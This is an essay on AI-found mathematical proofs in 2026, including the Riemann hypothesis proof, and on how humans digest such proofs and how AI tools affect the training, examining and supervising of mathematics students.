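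Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, gives Sawin's value as 0.014114, which is so small that the factor n^0.014114 reaches 10 only when n is about 10⁷¹. The best known upper bound is still n^(4/3), so most of the problem remains open. Senger had worked on that bound between 2015 and 2021 and got stuck. He published his unfinished attempt on 27 May because people were suddenly interested again, so in this case the machine's proof drew people into the field.

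The result was easy to understand because the proof was 18 pages long, its ingredients were familiar to number theorists, and nine very strong mathematicians chose to work on it. Few of the 722 papers in October are likely to have had readers like these.

### A refuted hypothesis and a bare counterexample

People also quickly simplified the proof that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions, each on at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods take fewer, but under the hypothesis the number must still grow exponentially, as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, together with a Lean proof. Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within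 days.

The speed was probably due partly to the kind of result it was. Refuting the hypothesis means describing a faster algorithm, which an expert can follow step by step, cutting unnecessary parts. Many computer scientists also had a reason to look, because they had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. Those results have now lost their support. Somebody has to work out which ones can be saved, and this will take much longer than simplifying the refutation.

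The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows a different gap between checking and understanding. Anyone with a computer algebra program can confirm in seconds that Alpöge's map sends three points to the same point, but this check doesn't show why such a map exists or where to look for others. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) lists in its references a separate piece by Tao called *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*.

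### What people can explain of the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof is at the other extreme. Alpöge first said there was no paper because it would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, and that the true figure is about 60,000. Alpöge also said he would bet that most of the material was unnecessary.

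He seems to have been right. A version of about 76,000 lines of Lean appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. The original had 17 million lines, more than 200 times as many. At 50 lines to a page, the shorter version would still fill about 1,500 pages with computer code.

The number of lines in a formal proof is a poor measure of how hard its ideas are. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the unit distance proof in 14,831 lines, and mentions another of about 33,000. Both assume two earlier theorems without proving them. Most of the 1.2 million lines in the longest version prove background results like these, which experts may already understand.

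By early December people could list the ingredients of the Riemann proof and describe roughly how Alpöge and Claude found it:

- Alpöge started in a simpler setting and then guided the search towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and he credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).
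- Tao's first impression, as Torres reports it, was that the proof uses arithmetic geometry and much of the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures and theorems that links number theory to the study of symmetry.
- The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought that it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, a few days after the release, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Experts have started to work on it. When the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Most forecasts about AI and mathematics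 this year have predicted slower progress than occurred, so it could also take months.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet awarded its million-dollar prize for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute holds that formal verification alone does not satisfy its rules, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

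De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something that people can share and follow and that gives them insight, so by their definition the 17 million lines are not yet a proof. People can define the word this way, but doing so obscures what has been achieved. Nobody needs to look for a counterexample any more, and the many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" now hold without the "if". Hadari and Koberda are more exact in saying that, on the day of certification, mathematicians could publicly justify accepting the theorem but could not yet say which of its ideas matter or where else those ideas might lead.

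### If the understanding stays inside the model

Some mathematicians fear that people will never digest AI proofs, because they won't need to. Suppose that an AI model has the ideas behind the Riemann proof stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can use them whenever someone asks a question that calls for them. People might then consult the model without learning the ideas themselves. Newer models would prove further theorems from the ones that older models had proved, and each round would add more mathematics that no person had worked through. Eventually few people would know enough to ask a searching question, and a mistaken definition or a misleading answer could go unnoticed.

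Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, compares this future to Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. Scientists in the novel spend decades studying an intelligent ocean on another planet and build an academic discipline around it, with rival theories and specialized departments, but largely fail to understand it. Koberda imagines an endless accumulation of verified theorems with almost no human mathematical activity.

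Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians who digested the unit distance proof, draws on Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", in which a library holds every possible book of a certain length. It therefore contains every truth, among vastly more nonsense. Lean could reject the false proofs, but it can't identify the theorems worth reading. Hadari and Koberda report that Litt separates two things a mathematical text used to show at once: that the subject had advanced and that the author was an expert. He cares more about cultivating human understanding than about preserving the current publication system.

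In June 2026 a number theorist wrote in Boston Review that many mathematicians imagined their defeat as a million-line AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The actual proof arrived five months later and was 17 times as long. The essay's main complaint is that AI companies keep their models and methods secret and sell access, whereas mathematics works as a gift economy, in which anyone may use an idea once somebody has explained it. If the best understanding of a subject is held in a company's private model weights, mathematicians can buy answers but cannot inspect, teach or freely share that understanding.

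The same essay cites an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which people rely so heavily on AI for particular problems that human knowledge eventually collapses. The model shows that this can happen under its assumptions, but not how likely it is in mathematics, which many people study because they enjoy it.

Koberda gives the most practical reason to worry. Human experts provide a second source of judgment, which he calls epistemic redundancy, and they can question and sometimes overrule a machine's conclusions. Airlines likewise still employ highly trained pilots, although an autopilot can do much of the flying. He also points out that someone with little training can get a model to write a sophisticated argument, but finding a subtle error in it may take years of study.

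Lean weakens this argument considerably, because people do not have to understand a formal proof to know that it is correct. They do have to understand the statement and its definitions. Redundancy is still needed for checking those, and for checking ordinary written proofs, which made up more than half of OpenAI's October release. The ability to check could therefore survive with far fewer experts than today, though they would have to be spread across every part of the subject.

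Hadari and Koberda object to depending entirely on AI systems that people cannot question, replace or govern, even if those systems never made a mistake. They do not object to dependence in general. Mathematicians already depend on colleagues, libraries and theorems whose proofs they have never read.

### Whether a model understands

People who say that the understanding is "in the weights" assume that a model can understand mathematics. Philosophers disagree about what that would mean, and the *Boston Review* essay lists several recent definitions. Under one, understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it. Under another, it means having the abilities that let someone reason successfully about the subject.

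Current models understand a good deal by the second definition. They can adapt Euclid's proof to new families of primes, identify where an adaptation fails, and repair it. A teacher who saw a student do this would not doubt that the student understood. But the models' abilities are uneven, and a model may prove a hard theorem and then describe its main idea badly.

Hadari and Koberda define understanding more strictly, as a grasp of how ideas fit together that must also be directed at an object. They leave open whether an AI system has this directedness. Performance tests seem unable to settle the question, since a system that has it and one that lacks it could give the same answers.

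The fear about weights applies whether or not a model fully understands the Riemann proof, because no person understands it yet. A human expert can teach, and colleagues can ask the expert how the idea arose. A model can teach too, but its account of how it found a proof may differ from what happened inside it. Moradifam calls this a new form of epistemic opacity. With older software, people could at least read the procedure the computer followed.

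### Getting the ideas out

The simplest reply to the fear is that models can write explanations. By 28 November, eight days after the Riemann proof came out, Casey Dunn of Yale University had used Claude Fable 5.2 to build *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), an interactive website for beginners with a chapter on the proof. Hadari and Koberda acknowledge that many of OpenAI's October papers contain sophisticated explanations and unexpected connections between ideas. AI systems also earned passing grades in the second round of First Proof, where the grades depended partly on the quality of the writing.

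If good explanations cut the reading time from 40 hours a paper to four, one expert could get through the October papers in 2,800 hours, or about a year and a half. Somebody would still have to read them, and would need some way to tell a sound explanation from one that is merely convincing.

Developers could also train models to write simpler proofs. This is easy to start in Lean, because a computer can confirm that a shorter proof is still correct and reward the model for each line it saves. But length is a poor measure of clarity, since a one-line Lean proof that relies entirely on a built-in routine explains nothing. Tao warns about this kind of target, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. A better reward would depend on whether a reader who has studied the proof can solve a related problem.

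Researchers have tried something close to this in chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned only by playing itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could learn ideas that AlphaZero had found for itself.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero rated best and a worse line that it had examined. They looked for combinations of these numbers that were consistently higher along the better line. Each combination was a candidate concept that had no name.

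Most candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers applied two tests. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly showed a concept, and kept the concept only if this version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also compared AlphaZero's games with games between human experts to discard concepts that people already used.

Four top grandmasters then took part in three stages. They first solved puzzles built around the concepts. Next they studied similar puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred moves. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts, without help. All four did better in the last stage than in the first:

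| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The players worked out the ideas from examples, without any verbal explanation from the researchers. So people can learn at least some of the ideas a superhuman system uses, even when nobody has put them into words.

But the evidence is thin. Each player solved only a dozen or so puzzles per stage, and the fourth player's gain was about one extra puzzle. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. It also didn't test whether the players remembered the ideas months later or used them in real games.

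A model's mathematical ideas would be harder to evaluate than its chess concepts. A chess concept has to help someone choose a move, which AlphaZero can judge at once, whereas the value of a mathematical idea may become clear only after years. But the mathematical ideas would be easier to teach, because language models can talk and AlphaZero cannot. Been Kim, one of the researchers on the chess study, and several colleagues proposed in 2025 that models should actively teach people what the models have learned. A model would use conversation to work out what a person already understands and adjust its explanations to fit. The proposal has not been tested in an experiment on mathematicians. The best evidence that people can get new mathematical ideas from a model is still the unit distance proof, where nine experts did so by reading 18 pages.

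## How research skill forms, and what is lost when AI does the student's part

Someone who can follow a proof can't necessarily find one. Learning to find proofs takes years of practice, mostly on problems that matter little in themselves, and AI can now solve most of those problems for the student. Few people doubt that a student who lets it do everything will learn less, but they disagree about how much help is too much and whether the traditional practice was ever the best way to learn.

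### What each step teaches

Training starts with exercises, in which students practice a new definition or technique until it is familiar. The teacher has the answers, so students learn of their mistakes within days. But students know that the statement in every exercise is true and that the tools in the current chapter are enough to prove it, while a researcher has no assurance of either.

Failed attempts teach students to work without these promises. A student who tries to prove something slightly too general, and finds the step that fails, learns what the missing hypothesis was for. After many such failures, students begin to distinguish technical obstacles, such as a long estimate that needs only patience, from conceptual ones, where an idea is missing. Koberda lists this ability among those that come from an apprenticeship in mathematics, along with a sense of which conjectures are interesting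 and which generalizations are artificial.

A first small research problem brings these skills together. The student has to decide which special case to try, when to stop looking for a proof and look for a counterexample, and whether to abandon an approach after two months. Throughout, an adviser corrects the student's judgment as well as the proofs, pointing out things that papers rarely record. For example, a correct lemma (a minor result used to prove a bigger one) may be more general than the project needs, or three people may have tried the same approach years ago and given up.

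This account rests mainly on mathematicians' memories of their own training, though researchers have tested small parts of it. In 2014, for example, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis found that students understood proofs better after training in how to explain each step to themselves. Koberda accepts that some of the traditional struggle built skill and some was wasted time, but nobody has measured how much was wasted.

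### Problems that suit both beginners and machines

The open problems that a beginner can solve tend to resemble ones that people have already solved and need only techniques that a student can learn in a few months. AI is especially good at problems like these. Terence Tao has warned that the problems given to beginners are now largely ones that AI can solve.

Daniel Litt's assessment in February 2026 helps to explain the overlap. *Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians* (Yang, Mulat and Chen, 2026) summarizes his view that much research consists of adapting known techniques, and that models do best when similar results already exist. Models are also cheap to use. *AI × Learning* (Yisu, 2026) puts the computing cost in the second round of the First Proof challenge at $10 to $1,000 per problem, which is less than an American doctoral student typically earns in a month.

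A research problem that AI can solve is still good training for a student. Students have always learned from exercises that the teacher could solve in a minute, and a student who solves a research problem alone learns as much as before. But it is harder to keep going through a third week without progress when a model could supply the answer in an hour, and someone else may use one to solve the problem first. A supervisor could look for problems that AI can't solve, but most of those are too hard for a beginner as well.

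According to Yisu, Tao said in his July lecture that people should "tightly restrict the use of AI tools" in education and training, even if researchers adopt the tools on their own terms.

### Productive and premature offloading

Anyone who restricts students' use of AI must still decide which tasks students should do themselves. Koberda suggests judging a task by what the student would have learned from doing it. Offloading is productive when it removes drudgery or frees attention without weakening the skills a mathematician's judgment depends on. It is premature when the student would have formed those skills by doing the task.

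What a person loses by giving a task to AI depends on what they already know. An experienced analyst loses nothing by asking a model to work out a routine integral, but a student who has never learned the method loses the chance to learn it. No fixed list of permitted tasks will therefore suit everyone. Students are also badly placed to judge which tasks to give to AI, because they don't yet know which skills they will need.

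Koberda proposes that graduate students work in two modes. In independent mode, they work without AI to build or test an ability that AI would otherwise supply. In augmented mode, they may use AI in their research as aggressively as they like. He does not treat independent mode as morally better, and the tools it rules out depend on the skill in question. For example, a student practising how to plan a proof could reasonably leave the algebra to a computer.

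He thinks experienced mathematicians can hand over more to AI, but they still need to be able to rebuild the details of an argument, spot nonsense and think patiently about an unfamiliar problem. He does not claim to know exactly how much mathematicians can hand over, and he expects that finding out will take experiments and many years of collective experience.

### One lemma, three ways of using AI

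Suppose Clara, a student, needs the following lemma. If two whole numbers n and m have no common factor above 1, then for any two remainders a and b there is a number x that leaves remainder a when divided by n and b when divided by m. For example, if n = 3, m = 7, a = 2 and b = 4, then x = 11 works. The lemma is very old, but first research projects are full of small technical steps like it.

**AI from the start.** Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, recorded an undergraduate who asked a chatbot to solve almost exactly this problem. The exercise supplied two helper numbers. One, r, is chosen so that mr leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, and the other, s, so that ns leaves remainder 1 when divided by m. The answer is then

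x = amr + bns.

The chatbot swapped r and s. In the example above, where r = 1 and s = 5, the correct formula gives 74, which leaves the required remainders of 2 and 4. The chatbot's version gives 82, which leaves remainders of 1 and 5.

The student had said at first that they would try to make sense of the solution. But when the chatbot suggested checking the formula by substitution, which would have exposed the mistake in a minute or two, the student asked it to do the next step instead. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models would rarely make this mistake. But a student who accepts a correct formula without checking it gets just as little practice.

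**AI after an attempt alone.** Clara first spends an afternoon on the lemma. She notices that 7, 14 and 21 leave remainders 1, 2 and 0 when divided by 3, so she can get any remainder by choosing the right multiple of 7. Then she tries 4 and 6, which share the factor 2. Multiples of 6 leave only remainder 0 or 2 when divided by 4. No number can leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and remainder 2 when divided by 6, because it would have to be both odd and even. She now knows why the lemma needs the condition about common factors. She still can't see why the multiples of m give every remainder in general, so she asks a model for a hint on that point only.

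The model's hint is to check whether two of the first n multiples of m could leave the same remainder when divided by n. If im and jm did, n would divide (i − j)m. Since n shares no factor with m, it would have to divide i − j, which is impossible because i and j are different numbers between 1 and n. The n multiples therefore leave n different remainders, which are all the possible ones. Clara finishes the proof herself by adding a multiple of m that has the right remainder for n to a multiple of n that has the right remainder for m.

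**AI only to check the result.** Clara could also have found that last idea alone and asked a model to check the finished proof. This would have given her the most practice, but it might have taken her a week. She would also have relied on the model to check the proof correctly. Another student in Chen and colleagues' study was counting the five-card hands that contain exactly two jacks, and had chosen the other three cards from three different ranks, which misses hands such as two jacks, two kings and a five. The chatbot said that the method counted some hands twice, which sent the student looking for the opposite mistake. Lean would not misjudge a proof in this way, but its error messages may not help a beginner see which idea is missing.

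By Koberda's test, asking for the whole proof at the start is premature for Clara but would be productive for a number theorist who has proved dozens of similar lemmas. It might even be sensible for a geometry student who needs this one fact from number theory and will never work in the subject.

### What happened in a course on proofs

The undergraduate with the swapped formula was one of 153 students in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which is closer to research training than the other trials discussed here. The students were taking a Carnegie Mellon University course on logic, sets, relations and proof writing. After the first midterm, the researchers randomly gave about half of them access to two AI tools. One was an open-ended chatbot instructed to give hints and avoid complete answers. The other gave feedback only after a student submitted a proof. The remaining students got both tools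 after the second midterm.

Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, they scored about 2.5 points lower after adjustment for earlier results, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Doing better on homework evidently had not made them noticeably better at writing proofs on their own.

Once everyone had access, the researchers compared students by how much they used each tool. Among students with similar earlier scores and confidence, every additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the third midterm. The researchers found no such association for the feedback tool. About half of the chatbot's users had asked it for a complete answer at least once.

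The students chose how much to use each tool, so those who were already struggling may have sent the chatbot more messages. Less confident students did use it more. Chen and colleagues recommend against open-ended chatbots as tutors, but a correlation in one course can't support so strong a conclusion. The homework result is more reliable because early access was assigned at random.

The same pattern was stronger among high-school pupils. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of roughly 1,000 pupils unrestricted use of GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these pupils did 48 per cent better than a control group during practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. Other pupils used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints written by teachers and withheld solutions, which avoided the harm.

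Experiments on programming suggest something similar. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI while learning scored substantially worse than the others on a later test without it. Among the AI users, those who asked for explanations of the generated code did better than those who delegated the work. In a 90-minute exercise run by Bassner and colleagues, students with ChatGPT or an AI tutor that gave hints wrote better programs than students without AI, but did not learn significantly more.

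### Four trials of AI tutors

AI companies and universities offer tutors meant to avoid these problems, and four large randomized trials reported in 2026 tested them in ordinary courses. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* covers secondary schools in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) studied pupils in Tennessee who were behind in mathematics. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) tested one tutor across many subjects at a large US public university. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues) tested AI tools that instructors designed themselves.

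The trials measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | Usual mathematics lessons | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Pupils at 18 middle schools | Usual remedial sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
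| One US university | 2,379 undergraduates, 30 instructors | Sections of the same course without the tutor | −0.37 in final grades |
| 19 universities | 7,200 students in 55 classes | Classes that introduced AI a term later | +0.32 in supervised exams |

The differences seem to depend largely on how students used the tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers introduced each lesson, put the pupils in pairs to work with Gemini, and then led a discussion. The pupils asked for direct answers in only 5 per cent of conversations. The estimated effect is imprecise, however, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49, and Google was testing its own product.

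In Tennessee, pupils could open Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice site, with one click, but they mostly didn't. The typical pupil sent it a message in 17 per cent of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake, and only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The small gains were about what one would expect from Khan Academy without the tutor, based on earlier research.

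At the US university, students with the tutor became much less active on the course website, by 0.90 standard deviations. The tutor may have replaced activities that would have taught them more. Across all courses, including those with no directly comparable section, grades fell by 0.29, though this estimate is less certain. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, a later version of the paper, also reports larger estimated losses among first-generation students.

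Li and colleagues got the opposite result, and they counted only supervised exams, where students could not use AI. Most of their instructors chose to make students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. That fits Koberda's account, but the trial was too small to show which designs worked. The instructors had also volunteered to build the teaching tool, so they may have used it better than their colleagues would.

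Better evidence comes from experiments that give all students the same AI but randomly vary how they are steered to use it. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four of them, students steered towards hints, explanations or their own notes later scored higher without AI, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, the steering made no clear difference to what students learned.

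### From coursework to research

None of these trials followed doctoral students through a research project. Most lasted weeks or a single term and ended with a test on taught material. They did not measure whether students could choose a good problem, recognize a dead end or keep working for months without knowing whether a conjecture was true. Li and colleagues included 25 graduate classes, but these were taught courses in applied subjects such as statistics and forecasting.

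The Tennessee pupils were also in compulsory remedial sessions, whereas research students have chosen mathematics and usually like it. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were better at mathematics at the start gained more. Both observations suggest research students could benefit more than the average pupil.

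But research students also have stronger reasons to delegate work to AI. An undergraduate who lets AI do the homework will usually find out at the next exam that they haven't learned the material. A doctoral student may have no comparable test for years, and meanwhile a finished paper brings praise and perhaps a job. Koberda regards this reward for authorship as a major obstacle to using AI carefully in training.

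*Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes three experiments in which AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading, but when they later worked without it, they gave up sooner and did worse. The drop in persistence is the finding that should worry supervisors most, because researchers spend much of their time stuck. If regular help makes people less willing to keep working on a problem when they are stuck, it could do more damage in a PhD than in a school course, though nobody has tested whether the effect lasts for months.

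The size of an effect on a school test is therefore a very poor guide to the effect on a doctorate. Two simpler findings should still apply to doctoral students. Good work done with AI is weak evidence of what a student can do alone, and students tend to learn more when they ask for explanations than when they ask for answers. Both findings follow from how people practise a skill, and practice is just as necessary in research.

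### The case for using AI early

People compare AI with an ideal apprenticeship that many students have never had. Their adviser may be busy, work in a slightly different field, or see them for an hour every two weeks. If nobody in the department knows a particular technique, a student can lose a month to a confusion that an expert would clear up in five minutes. A model is available at any hour, and students need not be embarrassed to ask it the same question three times.

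There is good evidence that AI can teach. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, a standard admissions test for graduate school, gained as much from AI tutoring as from human tutoring. Oreopoulos and Low describe a Harvard experiment in which students learned roughly twice as much in a physics lesson from a specially built AI tutor as from a well-designed class. Contractor and Reyes tested ordinary ChatGPT, giving 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later result could more easily be due to chance. The gain seemed to fade for the few who had used AI only to do the work for them.

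There is some evidence against making students try alone first. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly divided 334 university students preparing for an exam into groups. Students with an AI tutor did 0.23 standard deviations better than those with only a textbook, and students who could use the tutor throughout did 0.21 standard deviations better than those who first had to read on their own. Early help is valuable in reading because a student who misunderstands page two may waste the next hour. The finding may not apply to proving theorems, since a student who fails to prove a lemma may still learn why it is hard.

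AI could also let students reach harder questions sooner. Clara might prove one lemma of each kind herself, leave the other twenty to a model, and spend the months she saves on the main idea of her project. She could also use AI to test a conjecture on thousands of examples before trying to prove it. Koberda worries about students offloading work too early, but he also thinks AI can speed up learning to a degree that earlier generations could hardly have imagined.

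He cautions that good judgment depends on technical skill. To decide that twenty lemmas are routine, Clara has to know what a routine lemma looks like, and mathematicians have so far learned this by proving many of them. Perhaps students could learn it faster by reading and criticizing hundreds of machine proofs. The grandmasters who picked up new ideas from AlphaZero's moves are a hopeful precedent, but they were already among the best players in the world.

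Koberda writes that it is still unclear whether AI offers a shortcut to this kind of judgment. A fair test would randomly assign new research students to different rules on AI use and, a year or two later, compare how well they handle an unfamiliar problem alone. Few departments admit enough students to run such a test on their own, and the models would change before the results came in. Meanwhile, a supervisor could ask for an honest attempt at anything central to the student's field before AI is used, then let the student ask it narrow questions, and relax the rule as the student improves. An attempt at a lemma might take an afternoon, and the practice could reduce the risk that the student spends years on a PhD and finishes unable to prove one.

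## How courses, examinations and the PhD thesis could change

Koberda explains that examiners used to treat a good PhD thesis as evidence that its author had technical skill, enough persistence to learn a field, and some judgment about what mattered in it. Examiners can no longer safely infer these qualities, because a model may have done the work. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that models can produce a decent new result within an hour, with little or no human help.

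This also hurts honest students. A finished proof looks the same whoever found it, so a student who never used AI can't show this with the thesis alone. Koberda thinks students should disclose their use of AI, but even with disclosure, examiners can no longer infer from a proof in a thesis that the student found it.

Gross, Shvadron and Zhang found AI writing in 29 per cent of US science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026 and in none from before 2023, as Weinberg reports in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (2026). This figure measures only the prose and does not show whether the ideas came from AI. Some of these students may only have polished their English, while a student who rewrote a model's proof in their own words would not be counted.

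Most of the proposed replacements therefore test the student in person, and they begin long before the thesis.

### Homework that a model can do

Richard Borcherds, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Berkeley, now gives students credit for handing in homework on time, whether or not the answers are right. He thinks that marking for correctness encourages students to use AI and penalizes the honest ones (Greenwood, 2026, *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*). He admits that his approach is "not a very good system". Students have less reason to cheat, but the teacher can no longer use homework to judge what they have learned and has to rely on supervised exams.

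Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, would instead set different rules for different purposes. He recommends four kinds of assignment, following a scheme by Hyman:

- **No AI:** closed-book tests, oral explanations and basic calculations.
- **AI as tutor:** the model may explain, quiz and give hints, but students produce the work themselves.
- **AI as collaborator:** students may use a model for drafting, debugging or criticism, and they check and declare its help.
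- **AI as object of study:** students get a proof from a model, mark every unsupported step and replace it with a valid argument.

Current models rarely make mistakes in proofs at the level of a first graduate course, so students who check a model's proof may find nothing wrong. A teacher can avoid this by planting an error, and Glickenstein suggests exercises of this kind.

No teacher can enforce these limits on work that students do at home. Glickenstein uses a distinction from Corbin and colleagues between rules that work only if students obey them and changes to the assessment itself. Most university policies on AI are of the first kind. He advises departments not to rely mainly on AI-detection software. A teacher can change the assessment by asking a few students each week to explain their homework at the board, and then no longer needs to know who wrote the solution.

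### Qualifying examinations

In many American departments, PhD students must pass qualifying exams on the core subjects before they concentrate on research. Glickenstein would normally keep AI out of the timed written exams, since they are meant to show what a student can do alone. But he would give 20 to 30 per cent of the exam to tasks that test judgment, such as finding the flaw in a proof, repairing a false theorem or comparing two definitions.

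In one of his examples, a sequence of functions approaches a limit at every point. A student claims that if the areas under the functions also approach the area under the limit, then the convergence must be uniform, meaning that the largest gap between each function and the limit shrinks to zero. The candidate has to judge the claim.

It is false, and the functions x, x², x³ and so on, between 0 and 1, are a counterexample. Their values shrink to 0 at every point below 1 and stay at 1 at the point 1. The area under xⁿ is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to 0, the area under the limit. But however large n is, xⁿ equals one half at some point just below 1, so the largest gap between xⁿ and the limit never falls below a half. Glickenstein also asks for a nearby true theorem. The converse would do, since uniform convergence on an interval like this one forces the areas to converge.

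A student who had memorized the standard proofs might well fail this question. A current model would answer it immediately, so it tests the student only if the exam is supervised.

Glickenstein would allow AI in an examination only if the department redesigned the task. If candidates used AI on an unchanged exam paper, the department would learn more about the model than about the candidates. In a redesigned examination, candidates might use a model to generate several arguments, then check them, correct them and defend the result.

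Etingof and Gerovitch want oral examinations alongside supervised written ones to get better evidence of what students have mastered, though they don't expect to make cheating impossible. Examining 200 undergraduates for 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours, which few lecturers could spare, but examining 15 doctoral students for an hour each takes only 15 hours per examiner.

### The research years

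In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), a group of researchers in symplectic geometry advises supervisors to check whether AI can solve a problem before giving it to a student, just as they already check the literature. The group expects thesis topics to become more open-ended, and examiners to demand more independence and broader knowledge because students can get technical help from AI.

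In a survey of graduate students and postdocs, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), one anonymous respondent argued that supervisors should still hand out small projects that ChatGPT could do. The respondent's own first paper came from simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed, and that student became a mentor for the rest of the PhD. A supervisor could follow both pieces of advice by using small problems for training in the first year or two and checking only the main thesis topic against AI.

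The geometers also want students to record how they use AI, for example by keeping prompts and answers in a lab notebook, and to declare any idea, lemma or calculation that came from AI. Students should not give a commercial model their collaborators' unpublished drafts without permission. In his *Statement on AI usage for PhD students* (2026), Manuel Rivera of Purdue University likewise requires his PhD students to tell him whether and how they use AI.

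Many students pay for their own AI subscriptions. Of the 181 people who told Brandenberger and colleagues how they paid for a subscription, 62 per cent paid at least part of it themselves, and 23 per cent had access through a department or university. The geometers think institutions should pay, so that a student's progress doesn't depend on what the student or supervisor can afford.

Etingof and Gerovitch want graduate students to specialize later, publish less hurriedly and spend more time in seminars and reading groups. They also propose a small research lab, led by a faculty member, for students with a shared background. Etingof and Gerovitch describe how it would work:

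1. The group discusses a problem and the students take notes.
2. The faculty member asks an AI model to respond to the notes.
3. The group checks and discusses the response, with different students concentrating on different parts.
4. They write up the resulting ideas in a shared document and keep revising it, using comments from one another, from faculty and from AI.

Students in such a lab would form their own ideas before seeing the model's, and could then compare the two. They would also be less likely to work alone with a model, which the symplectic geometers consider a danger. Etingof and Gerovitch think the format could work from high school to graduate research, and would judge it by how much the participants grow as well as by the mathematics they produce.

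But group work can hide a weak student as easily as using a model can, because the shared document may not show that one student had most of the good ideas. A lab like this could be good training, but examiners would still need to question each student separately.

### What a thesis would contain

Koberda proposes a thesis and examination with five parts:

- A substantial mathematical contribution.
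- A narrative that explains how the problem arose, where the ideas came from and which approaches failed.
- A synthesis that places the result in the wider subject and explains what other mathematicians should learn from it.
- An account of machine help, covering what the student delegated, how they checked it and where their own judgment came in.
- A defence, the oral examination at the end of a PhD, that carries more weight than it often does now.

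A model could write most of the first four parts, including a convincing account of approaches that failed. A notebook kept over several years would make that account easier to check, but Koberda does not want disclosure to become forensic surveillance. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the defence.

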